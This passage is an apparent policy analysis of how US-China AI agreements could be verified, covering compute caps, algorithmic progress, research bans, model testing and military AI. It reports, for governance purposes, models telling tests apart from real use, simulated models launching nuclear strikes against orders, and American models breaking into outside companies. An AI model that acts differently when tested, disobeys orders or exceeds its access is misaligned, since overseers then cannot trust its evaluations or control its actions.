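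The two governments would also have to agree on which models are dangerous. The closest precedent Scher finds is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls and does not include China. In 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools they used to find and fix flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. The members could correct their wording, but a government that wrongly judged a model safe could not take back the weights once they were released. When judging a model, a government would have to consider what people might do with it years later, after retraining it or connecting it to better tools.

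### Requiring safety tests

A developer that has promised to test its models could skip the tests, or it could test a weaker model than the one it sells. MIRI's *Summary*, a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests catching a swap by requiring proof that the model is the same in both places. The check could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the test software and load it, together with the model, into a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip described earlier.
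2. The chip signs a report that includes a hash of the weights it tested.
3. The servers that answer customers later report hashes of the weights they are running. If the hashes match, the weights are the same.

Rivals would again struggle to trust the chip's signature. They might prefer to rerun a random sample of customers' requests on the tested model in a sealed room. Frequent updates would complicate either method. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer that adjusted its model every few weeks would have to keep repeating the tests, or agree with the other side on which changes were too small to matter. Checking the weights also wouldn't reveal tools that a developer connects to the model after the test, and these can make it much more capable.

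Determining what a model can do is harder than identifying it. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack during a test may only have needed better instructions. Scher notes that putting an upper bound on a model's abilities is not currently feasible. Part of the difficulty is that successes can be rare. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74 percent chance of seeing no success at all, while a criminal who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one. The tester could make more attempts, but the criminal could also raise the model's success rate by retraining it on similar tasks.

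A pass is also weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested, a problem described earlier. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in its *Notes* a study in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capability is also becoming harder to measure, at least for the skills that matter in AI research.

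A government can therefore promise a procedure more credibly than a result. A verifier could confirm that a developer had run the agreed tests on the model it sells and had held back any model that failed. A pass would still be fairly weak evidence of safety. Scher suggests also using tests during a halt in AI development, when rising scores would give inspectors a reason to look for secret work.

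### Restricting AI research

A scientist needs only an idea, some code and a small experiment to break a ban on research into better AI methods. Scher lists 28 ways to check for violations or make them less likely, without saying which research governments should ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve target companies and laboratories that have declared themselves, and five target declared chips. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

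The experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which around half of the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, eight H100s could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Small experiments often mislead, though, because many ideas that work in them fail in large runs, and others show only modest gains until the run is large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times that size.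 A secret group would eventually need larger runs to find out which of its ideas work at scale, and those runs would make it easier to detect.

Scher's most useful proposal builds on this by having inspectors, or their software, review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. A group that had invented a method in secret could not use it on the country's largest clusters without exposing it. It could still use the method on hidden chips, so the review works only as well as the search for undeclared data centres.

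#### Watching the people

Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer. Inspectors could interview the most likely violators, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview factory staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but that would also make a confession much less likely.

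Scher includes lie detectors as an extra layer but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. When few of the people tested are guilty, even a fairly accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people. If 50 of 10,000 researchers worked on a secret project, and a detector caught 80 percent of them but wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, it would flag 40 guilty people and 995 innocent ones.

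Whistleblowers look more promising, and Scher considers them and intelligence gathering probably the best defence against secret projects. The American financial regulator pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family, though only if their government let them leave.

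Known companies would face closer supervision. Inspectors could work in their offices full time, as American regulators have at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could record what researchers do on their work computers. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the rest. The inspectors would still need to know that the company had given the system all of its code and that nobody had tricked the system.

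These checks face an acute form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who can recognise a new training method can probably also learn it, so Beijing and Washington would each be letting the other study the work of their best engineers. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression.

#### If AI systems do the research

Scher's main worry is secret data centres, especially if AI systems learn to do most research before an agreement begins. A secret project today needs chips and rare experts, who could reveal it. If AI systems did the research, the project would need few people besides guards. Inspectors could monitor what AI systems do on declared chips, and few people would object on privacy grounds, but running a capable model takes relatively few chips. Scher remains unsure how easy the restrictions would be to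 verify.

#### Deciding what counts

A ban also needs a definition of the research it covers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using published methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may differ for frontier models. Still, a ban that covered new algorithms but not better data could miss much of the progress.

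Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would cover everything AI companies do. They propose a narrower one that exempts some safety and product work, but they would rather restrict some harmless research than let companies relabel capabilities research as exempt. That preference seems sensible for a rule that companies will try to get around, but it would probably make the rule more expensive and less popular.

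### How better methods erode a cap on compute

Any improvement in methods or data, whether secret or permitted, weakens a fixed cap on training compute even if no one breaks it. If two governments ban runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start needs only 10²⁵ a year later. By then, a developer that stays just under the cap can train a model that would have taken almost 10²⁷ operations when the agreement began.

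Hidden chips become more dangerous at the same rate, even if their number doesn't grow. About 7,900 H100-equivalents can complete 10²⁶ operations in a year. If training became ten times more efficient each year, 790 could produce an equally capable model a year later, and 79 the year after that. Those 79 chips would use about 55 kilowatts, as much as a small workshop might.

#### How fast methods improve

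Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, gives tenfold a year as his best guess for training as a whole, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate at the high end, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of ability.

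| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Operations needed after a year to match a 10²⁶ run | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 2024 study of 231 models | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 28 months |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10-fold | Ho | 10²⁵ | 12 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and because models soon reach top scores on the tests used to compare them. Some studies cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The highest estimate may include models that took little compute to train and learned from the outputs of models that took more, which a developer at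 the frontier could not do.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may also overstate what would happen under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large runs far more than small ones. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain. Stopping runs from growing would therefore reduce the gains from such changes. Making the research illegal would also deter researchers, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

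In September 2026 the American company Magic announced that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the run at about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, around half of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Sixteen H100 chips could do that much arithmetic in about nine months, although their memory might be too small for the model.

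A cap of 10²⁶ may already be too high to restrain much. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that Anthropic stated in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than that. The post calls this bad news for agreements based on monitoring compute. A reply points out that the company's largest models may have used more.

#### Lowering the cap every year

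Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those above 10²², and would let the governments change both limits. The starting ban is already strict enough that it would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

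Governments would have to decide how fast to cut the cap without knowing how fast efficiency was improving. If they cut the cap tenfold a year and efficiency improved only threefold a year, after three years the cap would be 37 times stricter than intended. If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, the cap would be 216 times looser than intended.

Each cut to the approval threshold would affect more ordinary users, making the rules harder to enforce and adding to the opposition. The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models but acknowledges that they would forgo some benefits of better ones. It also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. That would affect universities, hospitals and small companies as well as AI developers. After two tenfold cuts, the approval threshold would be 10²⁰ operations, which a single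 H100 can complete in three days. A student training a small translation model might need a permit. MIRI says that most gaming chips are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that governments will eventually have to revise the definition of AI compute.

#### Capping something other than compute

A cap on what training produces would not need constant lowering. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Methods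 may be improving much faster than before. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a less alarming explanation, that OpenAI had fixed old problems and applied two years of research at once.

A loss limit does not account for reinforcement learning, an objection Kaplan (2026) raises on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so might comply with the limit. A loss limit would be a useful addition to a compute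 cap, but a poor replacement for one between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. An auditor could check the totals against the traffic records described earlier, but would still have to decide which work counted as capabilities research.

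### Keeping humans in military decisions

Breaking a promise to involve humans in military decisions, like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, would leave the least evidence of all. An officer could do it by changing a setting so that a drone fires without waiting for approval. The drone would look the same from a satellite, carry the same missile and perhaps fly the same route. INF inspectors could tell two similar missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, but software gives off no comparable signal.

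Reading the software would help only a little, because the owner could replace it after the inspection. The code might also show an enemy how to jam or deceive the weapon, so armed forces would be very reluctant to reveal it. Inspectors cannot yet rely on methods for studying the inner workings of AI models either, because, as Fujimoto and Benz observe, these methods do not produce conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

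Combat might provide evidence that drones were choosing targets without human approval, for example if a group kept choosing new targets after jamming cut it off from its operators. But that evidence would come only after the fighting had started, and it would not prove a violation if the promise required only that a person order the operation.

Software that advises commanders makes the promise even harder to define. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme that uses AI to sort information from every branch of the armed forces and speed up commanders' decisions. The Pentagon's strategy also calls for connecting it to nuclear command. Defence contractors sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks. A commander who approved 200 proposed strikes in an hour would have an average of 18 seconds for each. A human would have taken part in every decision, but a foreign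 government could not tell how much thought the commander gave each one.

Each side still has reasons to keep humans involved in the gravest decisions. In simulations that Fujimoto and Benz review, five language models playing national leaders all tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These were games with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current military systems, but a government would be reckless to ignore the possibility of similar behaviour. A promise to keep humans involved is close to an unconditional measure for the gravest decisions, but more like a conditional limit in air defence or drone combat, where waiting for a person could mean losing the fight.

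Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on military AI. They point to confidence-building measures, in which countries explain what they are developing without agreeing to limit it. The two militaries could also agree on rules for actions they can observe, such as how close an armed drone may come to the other side's ships. A ship's radar can measure that distance whether a person or a program is flying the drone.

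## The dispute over seeking binding limits now

Because so many limits on AI would be hard to check, some American writers think Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but refuse to sign any agreement that restricts the technology. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that a country that honours an agreement will fall behind one that cheats, and that cheating is unusually hard to spot in AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire adds that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith.

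R Street opposes any enforceable limits on American AI companies. McGuire, who handled AI policy towards China in Biden's White House and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia, wants a binding agreement eventually, but only after the United States has pulled much further ahead. Both accept talks in the meantime. R Street would use them for crisis channels and voluntary norms. It considers the Treasury, which leads the American side, unsuited to setting technical rules, and worries that officials who need something to announce at a summit will let the talks drift into commitments. There is little sign of that so far, since neither government has promised to restrain its own AI development.

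### The lesson of the Washington Naval Treaty

R Street's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships by tonnage. R Street writes that the treaty seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan left and built as it liked, after the other countries had planned their fleets around the limits. R Street cites the biological weapons ban as an example of secret cheating.

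The naval example supports the point about complying alone better than the point about detection. Japan did break the rules in secret, as Downs and his co-authors note, but R Street objects to what Japan did after leaving the treaty. Japan left openly, giving notice in December 1934, and the limits stayed in force for two more years. The other powers had time to respond, and better inspectors would not have made them do so.

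R Street also leaves out a case, much as the British railway memorandum did. It compares a treaty that Japan left with one that everybody kept, but does not consider how the United States would have fared with no treaty, when Japan could have built warships freely from 1922.

An AI agreement could require notice of withdrawal too, and could keep inspectors in data centres until the notice period ended. But two years would be a long time in AI. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, a rival that starts six months behind catches up with a paused leader in a year or less, so the leader would probably have to restart its programme as soon as it received notice.

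### How far the leader could slow down alone

Complying with limits while a rival violates them is most dangerous for a country that is level with its rival or behind. The United States is ahead and could give up part of its lead without losing all of it, so its risk depends largely on the size of that lead.

McGuire put the American lead at eight months in May 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposed treaty, estimates that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which reported that in March the best American model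 was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. That percentage can't be converted into months. All these estimates were made before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

The chief executive of Anthropic has built a plan around the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees.
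- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, recounts that Dario Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September and that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it in general terms by that evening. Amodei writes that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

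The lead may stretch further than its length suggests, because part of Chinese progress comes from American models. Suppose a share *k* of it does, and would stop if American progress stopped. Each month of an American halt then costs the United States 1 − *k* months of its lead, so

longest halt = lead ÷ (1 − *k*)

| American lead | Longest halt if *k* is 0 | Longest halt if *k* is one half |
|---|---|---|
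| 6 months (MIRI) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 8 months (McGuire) | 8 months | 16 months |

Nobody has measured *k*. MTS Live's *America First* points out that Americans who accuse Chinese companies of copying also warn that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, and that these two claims are in tension. It suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones, and describes its own argument as speculation. Gan's model also gives 12 months for a six-month lead.

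*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures, also expects American restraint to slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. The United States could relax its rules if China sped up. One option in the paper would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish.

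AI Futures also gives an illustration, with numbers it calls highly uncertain. In it, going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and the United States could cut that to about 40 percent on its own while staying ahead of China. Unilateral restraint would then be well worth having, but the remaining risk would also make an agreement with China very valuable.

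Halting for as long as the formula allows would use up the whole lead, leaving no margin for a surprise such as a Chinese breakthrough. How much that matters depends on what China could do with a lead of its own. Amodei fears that it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would produce such dominance without the factories, minerals, energy and trained units that drones also need. Complying alone would be less dangerous than Amodei thinks if he overestimates the value of a lead of a few months.

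### Whether partial checks would be enough

R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count reveals little about its abilities. It also argues that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. The point about research is largely right, since a scientist can test a new method on a few chips. But the main proposals for limiting training would count chips and operations, which are much closer to tonnage than parameters are.

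McGuire writes that any AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. Yet he expects China to keep an agreement once the American lead has grown, because it would fear that superior American models would detect a violation and that Washington would punish it. He evidently thinks detection is possible under some conditions. If so, he disagrees with people who work on verification about what those conditions are, and about whether network taps and inspectors could make detection possible sooner than a two-year lead could.

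The checks would not need to catch every violation. In the earlier examples, a 20 to 32 percent chance of detection was enough. But a government that thought one violation could decide the race would want a higher chance than any equipment could provide for frontier training in late 2026.

The main reply to the claim that AI limits can't be verified is that refusing to prepare helps keep them unverifiable. Governments will not pay for tools to check an agreement they have ruled out, and they can then cite the lack of tools as a reason to rule it out. To avoid this, IFP wants the tools built before anyone decides whether to slow down. It also wants the government to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what point. If companies reached that point, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work. Even then,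 AI might improve much faster than it does today.

IFP takes no position on whether that point will ever come. It would tighten chip controls while using the dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification, so its plan and McGuire's are easier to combine with each other than with R Street's. Someone who shares R Street's fear of drift could object that governments tend to use the tools they have, but that objection is strong only if a limit would be harmful even when both sides kept it.

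In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese scholar Dong (2026) makes a related argument that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, the reverse of the usual advice. Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Because models change quickly and may behave differently when tested, the checks should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

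Dong teaches at Tsinghua University and does not speak for the government. The article is also about tests and records of models' behaviour, and leaves open whether China would accept a cap on training or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Still, it is evidence that Americans are not the only ones who want verification.

### Whether Beijing would bargain in good faith

McGuire's distrust rests partly on the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. It also rests on the views of prominent Chinese military strategists, who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. It also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which McGuire thinks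 frightened Washington and Moscow into their first nuclear agreements.

Most of this is evidence that China dislikes signing such agreements, not that it breaks the ones it signs. McGuire calls China's record of compliance poor but gives no examples. One possible example is from the early 1990s, when the United States imposed sanctions over missile technology that it said China had sent to Pakistan after promising to follow international export guidelines. China denied breaking its promise. A more recent example is its 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets, which Kimmel calls short-lived. These are good reasons not to rely on China's word, but neither promise gave the United States a right to inspect anything, so they are weak evidence of how China would behave under inspection. The Soviet Union, for example, let Americans count its missiles during the same years that it was breaking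 the biological weapons ban.

The argument from the Cuban crisis is also somewhat oversimplified. McGuire writes that nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, but Washington and Moscow had both signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent and allowed inspections. He also wrote before American models broke into outside companies in July 2026. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock of those incidents has made both governments more willing to talk.

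The Center argues that serious talks need shared interests more than trust. The Communist Party's first aim is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. This gives Beijing a strong reason to want safe AI. Its reason to accept a cap on its own training runs is much weaker, especially if it worries mainly about American companies, as the Center suspects.

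Both governments could keep to a cap out of self-interest if they feared their own systems enough. Suppose a government values a decisive lead at 10 units and counts losing control of its own AI as a loss of 100. By the same formula as before, G / (G + L), racing ahead in secret stops being worthwhile once the government thinks the chance of losing control is above 10 / 110, or about 9 percent. MIRI's paper says many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. A government that believed this about its own project would have little reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. But officials planning a secret programme might easily persuade themselves that their own engineers would be more careful. If they put the chance of losing control at 2 percent, cheating would seem worthwhile again.

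### Proposals for the next round of talks

The writers who favour doing more with China disagree about how much to ask for.

Sheehan asks for the least. He proposes "safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two compare what they have learned. He expects the most important decisions to come from inside each country and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. This approach suits testing and similar measures as long as they cause little competitive loss. It does not help when each government would hold back only if the other did, and Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough.

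MacCarthy and Schonander propose a stricter version of the same idea. They want technical officials to meet regularly to discuss cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems without bargaining, so neither side would make its safeguards conditional on the other's. They criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as a route to mutual limits, and would put off red lines until a gradual process has restored some trust. Dong would presumably answer that this gets the order wrong. But their plan has a practical advantage, because when there is nothing to trade, each side has less reason to hide what it knows or to send negotiators instead of engineers.

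The Center for American Progress wanted the governments to start discussing pacing itself. It proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency line for AI
- a definition of a security threat serious enough to justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both sides should publish alignment and control research
- a joint statement by the two presidents on losing control of AI

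The September outcomes included the emergency line and a regular dialogue, but neither government has said the dialogue will cover pacing. The definition may be the most useful missing item, because both sides could draft one without making concessions, and neither can tell when the other would want to slow down until they have it. The Center suggests opening with an American briefing on the Hugging Face incident, followed by Chinese questions. This seems a good way to test whether Beijing wants a technical conversation, and Washington would reveal little new because much of the story is already public.

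MIRI's proposed treaty is the most far-reaching. The United States and China would lead a council that capped training, tracked chips and restricted research, possibly for decades. They would have to bring in every other country, because MIRI expects a deal between the two alone to fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up. The treaty therefore includes sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt forbidden projects. MIRI concedes that the plan would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. It accepts losing the lead because it thinks a race is likely to end in disaster whoever wins.

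Amodei also takes the danger of losing control seriously, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He thinks developers can build it safely if they slow down enough. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's earlier essay, which warns that AI could escape its makers' control and then treats Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. But Amodei did allow for both possibilities, writing that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and would be dangerous even if they avoided it. He gives less attention to the possibility that Beijing is as worried about misalignment as he is, which matters for bargaining.

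### What Chinese writers and state media ask for

In late August, before the talks with Bessent, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions. In a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, the post's first principle is that the two countries must distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and its second is that rules must bind American companies as well. The post suggests that Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks.

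The Center thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models. That assessment is generous, because the audits do not begin until January 2028 and the federal government's framework for releasing models was still secret when the Center wrote. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help more, although Beijing might not trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

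Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out similar terms in May, summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept a passive role in review systems defined by the United States alone. She thinks talks should cover a short list of serious dangers, so that "security" does not become an excuse to restrict ordinary AI products, open models or scientific exchange. She also wants poorer countries to have a say, which a two-country dialogue cannot give them.

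American officials have added to these suspicions. Fudan University's analysis notes that Bessent explained Washington's willingness to talk by saying "we are in the lead", and that he wanted to put American values into AI practices and spread them worldwide. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" have become tools of industrial policy, because standards written mainly in the United States determine who may use the best American models. For example, Anthropic gave selected institutions early access to its Mythos model but refused a Chinese think tank's request, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic had a security reason to restrict access, since Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, but a safety rule that excludes every Chinese institution is hard for Beijing to distinguish from a trade barrier.

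Most leading Chinese models are open, so Chinese companies would benefit commercially from a definition of security that never covered open models, whatever the danger. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press for limits on open models, which Beijing would see as an attack on its industry. Following this advice would keep the talks going, but it would leave unaddressed one of the main ways a dangerous Chinese model could reach criminals.

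### Trading chips for safety

Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity about AI, but American writers with views as different as McGuire's and Sheehan's want to keep chips out of the talks.

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope for good behaviour, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or tighten the controls. He favours tightening, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. By his figures, China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms, so it relies on chips it buys, rents or smuggles. Once China was far enough behind, he argues, it would see American AI as a threat and accept limits on itself in return for modest limits on the United States.

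This leverage is unusual because McGuire does not want to offer to lift the controls. Washington would instead offer to restrain its own companies. Beijing would have to believe that the United States would keep such a bargain with a two-year lead, when it had the least need to. Beijing might also respond to its growing weakness in some other way. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent. Tighter controls would help verification by allowing more time to respond to cheating, but hurt it by encouraging smuggling.

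The opposite bargain would give China better chips in return for safety commitments. Sheehan objects that a government will implement safeguards badly if it adopts them only as a concession, and MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading chips for restraint on open models. China could also abandon its safety programme once the chips arrived and keep using them for years. Washington could sell the chips in instalments, but it could not take back those already delivered.

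Events in 2026 complicate the idea that Beijing mainly wants American chips. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, with a limit of 75,000 each, or up to 750,000 chips in total. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the sales could have increased China's total stock, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by more than a quarter. As of 25 May, Nvidia had delivered none. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Trump said China had declined to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University blames the American conditions and says China will not accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. On either account, Beijing was willing to forgo a large number of chips,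 so Washington may overestimate what it could get in exchange for them.

Amodei supports controls on both chips and the machines that make them. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, which Shultz calls a commercial concern presented as a national security one. Anthropic competes with those companies and would gain from the restrictions. Its interest is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong, and writers with no such stake have made much the same case.

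Keeping the subjects apart may be difficult in any event, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

| Disagreement | What it is about | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Can the United States slow down alone without losing its lead? | Payoffs | How much Chinese progress depends on American models |
| Is a Chinese lead worse than an unsafe race? | Payoffs | How often advanced models escape control, and how well safeguards work |
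| Could inspectors catch a forbidden training run in time? | Detection | Trials of verification equipment against people paid to defeat it |
| Does Beijing want safety, or mainly chips and time to catch up? | Intentions | Whether it sends engineers to the talks, and reports its own accidents |
| Does Washington use safety rules to hold China back? | Intentions | Whether it publishes its rules and applies them to American companies |

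R Street's stated objection depends heavily on detection, so successful trials should weaken it. They would do less to reconcile Amodei with MIRI. Both want verification, but they disagree about whether a Chinese lead or the race itself is the greater danger, which network taps cannot measure.

Bessent's remark that the Chinese "won't pause" could reflect any of the three kinds of disagreement, though it sounds like a claim about intentions. Beijing might refuse because it doubts that Washington would pause, because it could not check whether Washington had, or because a pause would lock it into second place. Inspectors could help with the first two. The third would remain even if verification were perfect, so Washington would have to offer something in return, such as tighter limits on the side that is ahead.
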